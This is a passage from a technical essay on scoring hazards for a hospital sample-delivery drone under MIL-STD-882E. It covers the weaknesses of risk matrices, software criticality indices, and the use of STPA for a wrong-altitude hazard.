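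It is worth testing how much the result depends on the least certain input, which is probably the chance of hitting someone. That chance depends on how crowded the streets are, how far away people can see and hear the aircraft coming, and whether it tumbles or glides.

| Chance of hitting a person | Deaths per aircraft life | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.00025 | 1D | Serious |
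| 1 percent | 0.0025 | 1C | High |
| 10 percent | 0.025 | 1B | High |

A tenfold increase or decrease in the estimate changes the code, but only the decrease changes the risk level. The same is true of a tenfold change in how often the aircraft loses lift. Engineers don't need to resolve a disagreement between 1 percent and 3 percent, because any estimate from 0.4 percent to just under 4 percent gives 1C.

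Getting from High to Medium is much harder. The rate of deaths would have to fall more than 2,500-fold, because the Remote level covers a thousandfold range while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold one. Making the aircraft a hundred times safer could change the code by only one letter.

### Worst credible or most likely outcome

With the assumptions above, an aircraft loses lift 0.5 times in its life on average, and in 99 of 100 falls it hits the ground, a roof or the river and hurts nobody. The team therefore has to decide whether to score the usual outcome or the fatal one.

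The Department of Defense has changed how its system safety standard defines severity. In *MIL-STD-882C*, severity meant the consequences of the "worst credible mishap". Revision D changed this to the "most reasonable credible mishap", which would let a team argue that the reasonable case is a broken aircraft on an empty pavement. Revision E's definition uses neither phrase. It refers to the size of potential consequences, and each severity category lists what a mishap "could result in". That wording is closer to revision C's, but it doesn't specify how far-fetched an outcome must be before a team may ignore it.

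The safest approach is to score each plausible outcome separately. The standard allows this because its scores apply to the "potential mishap(s)" of each hazard.

| Outcome of losing lift | Times per aircraft life | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hits nobody; $40,000 loss | About 0.5 | 4A | Medium |
| Pedestrian survives with a lasting partial disability | Up to 0.0025 | 2C | Serious |
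| Pedestrian dies | 0.0025 | 1C | High |

The row then takes the highest risk level, which is High. Scoring only the most likely outcome would have understated the risk by two levels. Conversely, if a rotor regularly cuts porters' fingers and could in theory kill someone by severing an artery, a team that scored only the death might overlook the less severe injury that happens every month.

Both scores must refer to the outcome the team chooses. A team can easily take the severity from the death and the likelihood from the fall, which gives 1A and wrongly suggests that aircraft will repeatedly kill people. Taking the severity from the fall and the likelihood from the death gives 4C, a Low risk. The second mistake is more dangerous because nobody is likely to look at a Low entry again.

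### Per hour, per aircraft or per fleet

The choice of exposure can change the score just as much. Here is the same fatal accident at the same rate, assuming each aircraft flies 1,000 hours a year.

| Exposure | Expected deaths | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 0.0000005 | 1E | Medium |
| One aircraft for a year | 0.0005 | 1D | Serious |
| One aircraft for its life | 0.0025 | 1C | High |
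| Twenty aircraft for their lives | 0.05 | 1B | High |

The aircraft is identical in these rows. A supplier who wants a Medium rating could justify calculating the risk per flight hour, because the department lists flight hours as a possible exposure. The customer should therefore choose one exposure before scoring starts and apply it to every hazard. Otherwise the team may compare the risk of a battery fire per year with the risk of a fall per hour and conclude that the battery is the bigger problem.

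The life of one aircraft is a sensible default because the department's descriptions for single items refer to it, as did the numbers in revision D. But people in the town are exposed to the whole fleet. If the hospitals buy 20 aircraft, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, or about a 5 percent chance that the fleet kills someone before it is retired. With 2,000 aircraft, the expected number is 5, but the score per aircraft is still 1C. The log should give the fleet's size and the expected number of deaths next to the code. The department also advises defining the fleet's size, and in revision D it wanted this done before the assessment.

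### With or without existing controls

Suppose the concept sketch already includes a parachute that the team expects to prevent nine out of ten deaths. If the team counts the parachute, the likelihood falls to 0.00025 and the code changes from 1C to 1D.

The department defines initial risk as the first assessment of a hazard's potential risk and calls it "a fixed baseline". The team shouldn't overwrite it when the design improves, because the log has other fields for later scores. The definition doesn't specify whether to count features already in the design, but there is a good argument for leaving the parachute out. If the initial score includes it, the log doesn't show why the aircraft needs one. An engineer who has to save 800 grams may then remove the parachute, and the log will still show 1D. The team might also count the parachute's benefit twice, in the initial risk and again in the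 estimate of risk after controls.

A workable rule is to leave out of the initial score anything that is there only for safety, since nobody can score an aircraft with every useful feature removed. The initial score therefore ignores the parachute. The six rotors also keep the aircraft in the air during normal flight, so the assumed rate of one loss of lift per 10,000 hours can account for the aircraft's ability to fly with one rotor stopped. The team should list the features it has counted, so that someone reviews the score if the rotors later change.

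### Scoring without data

A new aircraft has no accident record from which to estimate likelihood. Revisions C and D of MIL-STD-882 kept the 1977 advice that severity alone is usually enough early in design, but Task 202 in revision E formally requires both scores. Representative figures for likelihood are generally preferable, and where none exist the team uses the standard's verbal descriptions.

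*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) reports that the numbers stayed optional because a study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that making them compulsory could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty. It recommends numbers for high-consequence hazards and words for programmes with little or no failure data. This is sensible advice for a mature programme, but many early analyses, including H1, involve both high-consequence hazards and little or no failure data.

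Smith suggests, among other methods, having a working group of users, designers and other specialists agree on a level. This is quick, but the result is open to dispute. Records from similar equipment are better if the team counts the right event. Smith's example is the rollover of MRAPs, the heavy armoured trucks that US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The 20,000 trucks in use had rolled over 751 times in almost five years, and 21 of those rollovers killed a total of 32 Americans. Smith rates this as Occasional because it "will occur several times" across a fleet. That rating fits only the fatal rollovers, which come to about 0.00105 per truck, barely above the cut-off of 0.001. Rollovers of any kind come to about 0.04 per truck, which is Probable.

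Component data need a conversion before they are any use. If a part fails on average once every 100,000 hours and the exposure is 2,000 hours, the probability of a failure is

1 − e^(−2,000/100,000) ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 percent. This is another of Smith's examples, and the correct level is Probable, or B. The slide has "Remote (B)", which pairs the right letter with the wrong word. For a Catastrophic mishap, someone who copied the word instead of the letter would log a Serious risk instead of a High one. The result is also the likelihood of a failed part, and the team still has to work out how often that failure hurts anyone.

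A series of tests with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure probability. From 577 trials with no failures, Smith derives a limit of 0.0052 at 95 percent confidence, though the slide mislabels it as the probability of zero failures. If the true failure probability were 0.0052 per trial, 577 successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

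By the same arithmetic, the team would need about 30,000 flight hours without a loss of lift to be 95 percent confident in the assumption behind H1, that the aircraft loses lift no more than once in 10,000 hours. That is the combined service life of six aircraft, and the team so far has only a sketch. Flying a prototype for 100 hours without losing lift would only rule out rates worse than about one loss in 33 hours, at the same level of confidence.

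So the team has to make an educated guess and be open about it. For H1, the log could read "1C, plausible range 1B to 1D, chance of hitting a person not measured". The most useful thing to find out next is therefore how many people are on the street under the route at different times of day. The team shouldn't enter Improbable because nobody has heard of such an accident, since nobody would have heard of one with a new kind of aircraft.

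### Why only removing the hazard earns "Eliminated"

Revision E introduced level F, Eliminated, and Walker reports that contractors soon began to misuse it. According to Walker, the level fits only when the team has listed a possible hazard or causal factor and then found that it isn't credible, or when the designers have removed one and someone has confirmed the removal.

Under the standard, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a mishap to level F. These measures depend on people acting correctly every time, and the hazard remains when someone makes a mistake, such as when a technician who knows not to charge a dented battery fails to notice the dent.

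Engineering changes don't automatically qualify either. If the designers replace the battery connector with a soldered joint, the team can mark loose connectors as an eliminated causal factor, but H1 stays open because motors and batteries can still fail. If loose connectors had accounted for half of all losses of lift, the figure would fall from 0.0025 to 0.00125, and the code would still be 1C. Moving the route over the river would help more, but the aircraft could still fall on people on bridges and boats. The hazard disappears only if the aircraft never flies over people, for example because the hospitals send the samples by van, in which case the team would need to add rows for the van's hazards.

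In the standard's matrix, a hazard that could kill someone rates at least Medium even at level E, however unlikely the death. Level F marks the hazard as eliminated and takes it off the matrix, so no official has to accept the risk. Walker therefore wants teams to also review eliminated hazards when the design changes or a mishap occurs. For example, a technician who replaces the soldered joint with a plug to speed up battery changes brings back the old causal factor.

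## Errors that risk matrices introduce and how to limit them

The matrix in MIL-STD-882E can rank a small risk above a much larger one even when the team has scored both correctly. The standard's example numbers show this for two mishaps that damage only property.

| | Loss | Likelihood | Expected cost | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, likelier loss | $90,000 | 0.009 | $810 | 4C | Low |
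| Larger, rarer loss | $10 million | 0.000002 | $20 | 1D | Serious |

Expected cost is the loss multiplied by its likelihood, or what the programme would pay on average. The first mishap's expected cost is about 40 times the second's, but its risk level is two steps lower. Critics of risk matrices call this a ranking reversal.

Defenders can reply that expected cost isn't all that matters. A programme might pay $90,000 out of its repair budget, while a $10 million loss could end it, and society may reasonably weigh one catastrophe more heavily than many small accidents with the same total cost. But the smaller loss is 4,500 times as likely, so someone could rank the larger one higher on these grounds only if they considered it more than 4,500 times as bad, although it costs only 111 times as much.

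Special concern about catastrophes can't explain the ranking of another pair of losses, which differ in size by only 1 percent. A $9.9 million loss at a likelihood of 0.0009 has an expected cost of $8,910 and is coded 2D, a Medium risk. The $10 million loss in the table is far less likely and has an expected cost of $20, but it is rated Serious. The top category also has no upper limit. An accident that kills one pedestrian and one that kills 200 train passengers are both Catastrophic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the matrix gives extra weight to disasters.

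Much of the error comes from the width of the Remote level, which spans a thousandfold range of likelihoods. With a parachute, H1 (loss of lift over people) has a likelihood of 0.00025 deaths per aircraft life and the code 1D. Suppose a route over quieter streets then prevented nine in ten of the remaining deaths, and better motors prevented nine in ten of the rest. The likelihood would fall to 0.0000025, but the code would still be 1D, so the matrix would show no benefit from either change. Yet a 5 percent reduction would move a fatal hazard at 0.00105 from High to Serious.

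### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Some of these errors are unavoidable in any matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out which ones a designer can prevent, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the argument step by step. Probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and risk is one multiplied by the other. Red cells are the highest risk level and green cells the lowest. Cox set three conditions:

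- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with probability and impact both increasing, must cross a cell of some other colour on the way.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox required it only for red and green.

Weak consistency rules out many designs because a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher impact needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. For example, if the cells meet at an impact of 0.5, a green risk with probability 0.95 and impact 0.49 has a product of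 0.47, while a red risk with probability 0.55 and impact 0.51 has a product of 0.28. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Together, the three conditions allow only one three-colour pattern for a 3-by-3 matrix. If impact increases to the right and probability upwards, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. A 4-by-4 matrix also has only one possible pattern, with a block of four red cells at the top right.

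In the 3-by-3 matrix, every red risk is larger than every green risk. The smallest red risk is ⅔ × ⅔, or 0.44, and the largest green risk is 1 × ⅓, or 0.33. But the matrix still ranks some green and yellow risks in the wrong order. An event that is certain to happen and has an impact of 0.33 is green, with a risk of 0.33, while an event with a probability and impact of 0.34 each is yellow, although its risk is only 0.12.

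Safety engineers may not want Cox's pattern, because its green bottom row includes even the worst outcomes if they are unlikely enough. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E instead rates every hazard that could kill someone at least Medium unless the hazard has been eliminated. This causes some reversals, but it keeps fatal hazards from being overlooked among the Low ones.

The pattern doesn't apply directly to the military matrix, whose categories differ greatly in width. Weak consistency is still easy to check for financial losses. With the example numbers, the smallest expected cost in any High cell is $10,000 and the largest in any Low cell is just under $1,000, so every High risk has a larger expected cost than every Low risk. Any reversal in the matrix's ranking therefore involves a Serious or Medium risk.

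Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when probability and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events tend to be milder. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix might divide both scales at 0.5 and rate a risk Low if both values are below 0.5 and Medium if only one is above it. If every hazard's probability and impact add up to 0.8, a hazard at 0.4 and 0.4 has a risk of 0.16 and is rated Low, while a hazard at 0.7 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.07 and is rated Medium. Random guessing would rank about half of the Low-Medium pairs correctly, but the matrix ranks them all incorrectly because every Medium hazard in this example has a lower risk than every Low one.

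Real hazard logs won't be that extreme, but they probably show the same pattern. Cuts and bruises are common and deaths are rare, partly because engineers work hardest at preventing deaths.

A more ordinary problem is that matrices give different hazards the same rating. Talbot (2018) defends matrices but repeats Cox's warning that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. That figure depends on how the hazards are distributed, so it isn't an error rate for a particular hazard log. Still, a team with thirty hazards shouldn't expect a matrix to rank them from 1 to 30.

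### Why multiplying scores doesn't work

Many organisations number the levels on each scale from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The product therefore depends on how somebody chose to number the levels, and it isn't a measurement. Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts avoid this problem by looking up a code in a table instead of multiplying scores.

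Reversing the numbering is enough to show this.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product if 5 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | Lowest of five | Highest of five | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Fairly common minor injury | Middle | Second lowest | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Reversing the rating scale changes which of the two hazards the team addresses first, even though the information about them is the same. If 5 is the worst rating, the team starts with the minor injury, which has the highest product of severity and likelihood. If 1 is the worst, it starts with the catastrophe, which has the lowest product.

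Risk matrices differ in whether a high score means a high risk or a low one. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices and demonstrated one. Five of the papers gave the worst risks low scores, and the rest gave them high scores. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes one of Bratvold's drilling examples, in which "severe losses" ranked ahead of preventing a blowout until somebody reversed the scale.

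Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel made a similar criticism of category boundaries. There is no scientific method for choosing them, so many practitioners use the ones in their company's manual. To test how much the choice matters, they varied a multiplier that set the width of each category. In most of the scoring arrangements they tried, the ranking of the risks changed with the multiplier, and a small change in the boundaries could reorder the list substantially. They also point out that a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million would put a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

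They sampled only papers that promoted matrices, all from one industry, so the sample can't show how often matrices lead to bad decisions elsewhere. They also judged rankings by expected loss, which a safety engineer may reject as a measure for fatal accidents. But the problem with reversed scores doesn't depend on expected loss, since no sensible measure of risk should change when someone renumbers the scoring scale.

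### Experiments on how people read matrices

All of this is about the logic of the matrix, which may not predict how well people read it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found much theoretical criticism, including Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), but very few experiments. They ran two randomised online experiments in which members of the British public compared invented flood risks.

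The first study had 1,426 participants, who each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew with the risk, or a short paragraph of text. To answer the 18 harder questions, they had to understand that each step on the scale was much bigger than the last. Average scores were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

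In the second experiment, 1,273 participants saw levels that each represented a fivefold increase. The researchers labelled the levels either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Participants with the second set of labels averaged 10.39 out of 18, against 7.61 for the others, a moderate to large effect (Cohen's *f* = 0.41). The effect remained (*f* = 0.34) when the researchers excluded questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could answer directly from the second set of labels.

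The labels seem to matter more than the grid. Among participants given the geometric labels and a separate key, those who read plain text scored 10.91 and those who saw a standard matrix scored 10.32. Even the best group got only about 11 of 18 questions right, and the participants were reading risks that somebody else had already scored. Engineers who use matrices every week might do better, though they might also find the new labels harder at first.

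When participants in the experiments could reduce either the impact or the likelihood of a flood by one level, they slightly preferred to reduce impact, by 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weak evidence that people weigh severe outcomes more heavily, and weak support for a matrix that weights catastrophes as steeply as the military one does.

Colour may also distort decisions. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred to move risks from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. The leaflet gives no sample size or effect size, so the strength of the bias is unclear.

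A risk matrix could lead a manager to choose a control that prevents fewer deaths. Suppose the hospitals' aircraft has two fatal hazards, at 0.009 and 0.0011 deaths per aircraft life, both rated High, and the budget covers one control. One option reduces the first hazard to 0.0011, which is still High. The other reduces the second to 0.0009, which is Serious. The first option prevents about 40 times as many deaths, but only the second changes a rating. A manager who wants to show progress therefore has a reason to choose the second, and Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people do use matrices to demonstrate that a control has worked.

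Other experiments on colour used maps, and their results conflict. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, studied 1,700 people and found that colour had little effect, while numerical frequencies worked better than verbal labels. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found in three experiments that darker bands on a hazard map made people more likely to choose evacuation. A map reader deciding whether to leave home has a different task from an engineer choosing between controls, so neither result settles how colour affects decisions made with a risk matrix. Printing the numbers on the axes has better support than any particular choice of colours.

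### Sorting hazards and making decisions

The usual reply to critics is that nobody should make final decisions from a matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a screening tool. Talbot thinks the workshop discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and also points out that Cox never called for a ban. Cox concluded that matrices "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

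The argument that risk matrices only sort hazards is mostly right for a preliminary hazard analysis. The team has so little data that a calculated expected cost would be mostly guesswork, and the military matrix separates High financial risks from Low ones. But sorting is also a decision, because if the team never returns to the hazards it rated Low, it won't correct any mistakes in those ratings. The military risk level is also used for more than sorting, since it determines who may accept a risk.

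Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. According to the JPT summary, the burden of proof is on those who recommend matrices. That seems fair for an organisation choosing a method, but a contractor whose customer requires a matrix has to use one, and can at least reduce the errors.

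### Limiting the errors

The simplest fix is to make the scales logarithmic, so that each level is ten times the one below. The team can then add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents multiplies the numbers they represent. Each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, so two hazards whose totals differ by at least two are always ranked correctly, unless either falls in an open-ended category at the end of a scale. If the totals differ by one, the ranking may be wrong.

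MIL-STD-882E is already close to this, since its financial thresholds and most of its example likelihoods go up in tenfold steps. A programme could split Remote into three tenfold levels and, in the Catastrophic column, rate the highest Serious and the other two Medium. With the example numbers, no Serious financial risk would then have a lower expected cost than a Low one. However, some hazards that can kill people would move from Serious to Medium. That is a policy choice as well as a mathematical one, and a tailored matrix needs formal approval.

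The team should also plot ranges instead of points. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several ways to draw them, but a plain bar will do. H1 would be a bar from 1B to 1D. If its bar overlaps another hazard's, the team shouldn't claim to know which hazard is worse, and should check whether a cheap measurement could separate them.

The analysis should list catastrophic hazards separately, whatever their risk level, and give the largest plausible number of deaths for each. H1 would probably kill one pedestrian, while H2, the battery fire, could kill several patients if smoke reaches a ward. Both are Category 1, so the matrix can't show the difference. Someone should review every hazard on the list individually, including those that look very unlikely.

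Finally, the team should add up the risk across hazards, because a matrix rates each hazard separately. Suppose the log contains twelve other fatal hazards, each at 0.0008 expected deaths per aircraft life. Each is rated 1D, below H1, which is rated 1C at 0.0025 without the parachute. Together the twelve come to 0.0096, nearly four times as much as H1. For a fleet of 20 aircraft, all thirteen hazards add up to about 0.24 expected deaths, compared with 0.05 for H1 alone.

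Adding up the rows also guards against lowering scores, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a hazard. If an engineer splits H1 into separate rows for batteries, motors and connectors, and each accounts for a third of the deaths, each row has a likelihood of about 0.00083. One High risk becomes three Serious ones, although the aircraft is just as dangerous. The total stays at 0.0025 however many rows there are, provided the team counts each death only once. Double counting can occur if, for example, the assumed rate for H1 comes from records of all falls, which may already include some of the deaths in H3, the wrong altitude command.

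## Covering software, networks and machine learning

The team hasn't scored H3, the wrong-altitude row, yet and can't score it the way it scored H1. The H1 calculation started from a failure rate of one loss of lift in 10,000 flight hours, because motors and connectors wear out and people can count how often. Software doesn't wear out, and the flight software will read "80 metres above the ground" as "80 metres above sea level" from its first flight until someone changes it.

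The aircraft is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses and controls physical equipment. Preliminary hazard analysis is awkward to apply to such systems because it was developed around fuel, explosives and moving parts. An analyst searching for energy sources would find the 12 kg aircraft in the air, but not the number that sends it towards a crane. Leveson notes in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even if no component has failed.

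The usual remedies for hardware failures are also less effective against software errors. A spare motor helps when the first one stops, but a spare flight computer running the same software would make the same 50-metre error at the same moment. Flight tests could miss the error if the test field is at sea level, where the two ways of measuring height agree.

### Asking how a command can go wrong

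The Department of Defense requires the contractor to answer the four software prompts in Task 202, identify design criteria that control these errors, and include those criteria in the software and hardware specifications. The contractor must also cover software that other companies wrote. For the aircraft's altitude commands, the result might look like this.

| Prompt | What could happen | Possible design criterion |
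|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | The software starts a landing descent in mid-cruise | Accept a landing command only close to a pad |
| Missing | The pilot diverts the aircraft over a hill and no climb command follows | Climb to a preset safe altitude before any diversion |
| Untimely | The climb command arrives after the aircraft has reached the crane | Finish each climb a set distance before the obstacle |
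| Wrong size | The aircraft cruises 80 metres above sea level, 30 metres above the town | Reject any altitude that doesn't state what it is measured from |

H3 is the last row. The prompt alone wouldn't have led everyone to that criterion. Many engineers would read "wrong size" as a typing error and add a check that rejects altitudes above, say, 120 metres, but that check would accept 80 metres.

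### Degree of control instead of a failure rate

According to the Department of Defense, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Programmers usually write software for one application, so there is no failure history from identical parts to draw on. Under the department's standard, teams therefore assess software by the severity of the potential mishap and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

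Task 202 still requires an initial risk for H3. The team can get one by assuming the fault is present and estimating how likely the circumstances are to make it fatal. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that something taller than 30 metres will stand in the flight path during the aircraft's life, and a 5 percent chance that hitting it kills somebody. The probability of a fatal collision over the aircraft's life is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is Probable, so the code is 1B and the risk is High. A lower score would need an estimate of how likely the fault is to survive into service, which nobody can supply.

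For the software's own contribution, the team picks one of five control categories.

| Software control category | What the software does | Example for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect an error safely and step in | Flight software follows a route with no separate check on height |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | A separate height sensor can order a climb |
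| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | The pilot must confirm each altitude, and two separate systems check it |
| 4 Influential | Provides safety-related information, but the operator needn't act on it to avoid a mishap | A monthly report on battery ageing |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor provides or carries safety information | Invoices for deliveries |

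For H3, the flight software belongs in category 1 rather than category 2, because the remote pilot who is watching has no reason to step in. The pilot's screen takes its altitude from the flight software and shows 80 metres, as the pilot expects, and the pilot has no independent sign of trouble.

The planning function should also be in category 1, because the category depends on what a function can cause in the whole system. The planning tool sends the altitude straight to the flight software, so the aircraft can fly into the crane without anyone doing anything more. This function is easier to misclassify because the tool runs on an office computer and seems only to help a person make decisions, which would put it in category 4.

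### The criticality matrix and the level of rigour

The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

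The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software must go through:

- Index 1: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing
- Index 2: the same, without the code analysis
- Index 3: analysis of the requirements and architecture only, with in-depth safety testing
- Index 4: safety-specific testing only
- Index 5: no safety-specific work.

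H3 combines autonomous control with a possible death, so it has an index of 1, the highest criticality. If the team had put the planning tool in category 4, the index would have been 3, and they would not have had to analyse the tool's design or code. Adding an independent height sensor would make the aircraft safer and move the flight software to category 2, but the index would still be 1, so the software would need just as much work.

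The Department of Defense stresses that criticality is not risk, although the matrix looks like a risk matrix. An index of 1 means that the software needs a lot of scrutiny, but a team may then find nothing wrong. If the required tasks are unspecified or incomplete, the index does determine a risk level. For index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution as a High risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

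If the work finds a defect, an optional appendix suggests rating it by the number of independent safeguards left. A defect that could contribute to a death is High if no interlock would prevent the accident, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three do. The altitude mix-up starts at High. Adding a downward-looking sensor that triggers a climb would lower it to Serious, and adding a separate program that checks each route against a map of terrain and obstacles would lower it to Medium. A third safeguard would make it Low, although the main risk matrix never rates a remaining fatal hazard below Medium. Low is best read as the rating for this one defect, while H3 as a whole stays at Medium or above.

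Much of the extra work at index 1 wouldn't find this fault. A reviewer who compares the code with a requirement to "cruise at 80 metres" will find that they match. Analysing the requirements could catch the fault if somebody asks what the 80 metres are measured from, which they can do early in the aircraft's design.

### STPA on the wrong-altitude row

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed to cover accidents that can happen even when no part fails. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control and look for unsafe commands as well as parts that could fail. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA's four steps as working backwards from harm to safety requirements.

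The analysts first define the losses and hazards. Here the losses are a death or injury and a wrecked aircraft, and the hazard is an aircraft too close to an obstacle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) defines a hazard in STPA as a broad state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, so there are usually only a few. The analysts then invert each hazard into a constraint, such as "the aircraft must stay at least 40 metres from any obstacle".

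In the second step they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Commands pass from the planner to the planning tool and then to the flight software, which drives the motors. Altitude readings go back to the flight software and on to the pilot's screen. The finished drawing has two visible gaps. It includes no measurement of height above the ground and no way for the planner to learn about new cranes.

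The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Analysts consider what happens if a command is absent, if it is present but wrong for the situation, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. This is close to Task 202, but adds duration. For example, a climb might end at 60 metres when the crane is 70 metres tall. Each entry also has to include the context, which makes the mistake easier to see. For H3, the entry would be "the flight software commands 80 metres above sea level over ground that is itself 50 metres above sea level".

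Finally, the analysts work out loss scenarios, the reasons an unsafe command might occur. They look in particular at each controller's process model, which is STPA's term for its internal picture of the system. The planner's model uses heights above the ground, the software's uses heights above sea level, and the pilot's screen does not show the difference. Each of these suggests a requirement: a stated reference for every altitude, a conversion tested over high ground, and a display of height above the ground.

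In some scenarios, the equipment doesn't carry out a correct command, for example when a strong downdraught prevents an aircraft from climbing. In an STPA of a language-processing system, Crombie (2025) counted 86 scenarios that didn't start with an unsafe command. The command wasn't carried out in 23 of them and was carried out improperly in 33, and the other 30 concerned the controlled process.

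### How STPA compares with other methods

The largest claims for STPA come from an evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe how about 20 experts from aviation authorities, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. The experts did not see which problems had come up in operation until afterwards. Using STPA, they found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the earlier teams had overlooked.

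Withholding the operational problems was a good precaution. But the findings come from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The design also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second analysis, because a fresh team using the old method might have found some of the same flaws.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found that the two methods gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. They applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards, and compared the output with an STPA of the same system from an earlier study. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system. Sulaman had also led the earlier STPA, so knowledge from it may have helped with the FMEA.

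*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard assessment for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy parts. In functional hazard assessment, analysts ask what happens when each function of a system is lost or goes wrong. None of these studies tests STPA against a preliminary hazard analysis with equally skilled teams and equal hours, which is the comparison a project manager would want.

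STPA also has practical drawbacks. Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013), in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results*, examined its use on a plan for spacing aircraft in flight. The analysis had produced several duplicate requirements, and STPA offered no direct way to find duplicates or contradictions, or to rank requirements by importance. They estimated that new users need several days of training on top of months or years of safety experience. They advised adding STPA to the existing tools during concept development rather than replacing them. Their laboratory had a contract with the STPA team, which if anything makes their criticisms more credible.

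The best reason to keep the hazard table is that STPA doesn't rank hazards. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) makes this argument for self-driving cars. STPA can find hazards in which no component fails, but unlike the car industry's standard method, it doesn't support risk analysis. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, found a similar trade-off in methods other than STPA. The two older methods they reviewed can rank risks but are poor at finding failures that emerge from interactions. A newer one, which simulates how faults spread, is better at finding these failures but doesn't rank them.

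For the aircraft, it makes sense to do a preliminary hazard analysis of everything, then use STPA on the rows where software or people issue commands that could kill someone. H3 clearly qualifies. H2, the charging fire, can probably wait, because the team already found the main danger when searching for energy sources. The team should add the STPA scenarios to H3 as causal factors, not as separate rows, so that the score still covers the whole hazard.

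### Attacks as causal factors

An attacker could also make the aircraft fly too low, either by changing the altitude in the route file or by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals so that the software overestimates the aircraft's height and descends. Task 202 requires contractors to consider interfaces with other systems in a network, but its list doesn't include attacks. MIL-STD-882E also defines a mishap in terms of unintentional harm, so a strict reader might leave sabotage to the security department. But the aircraft could hit the crane and fall on the workers below whether the cause is an attack or a mistake, so the attack belongs in H3 as another causal factor, with the same severity.

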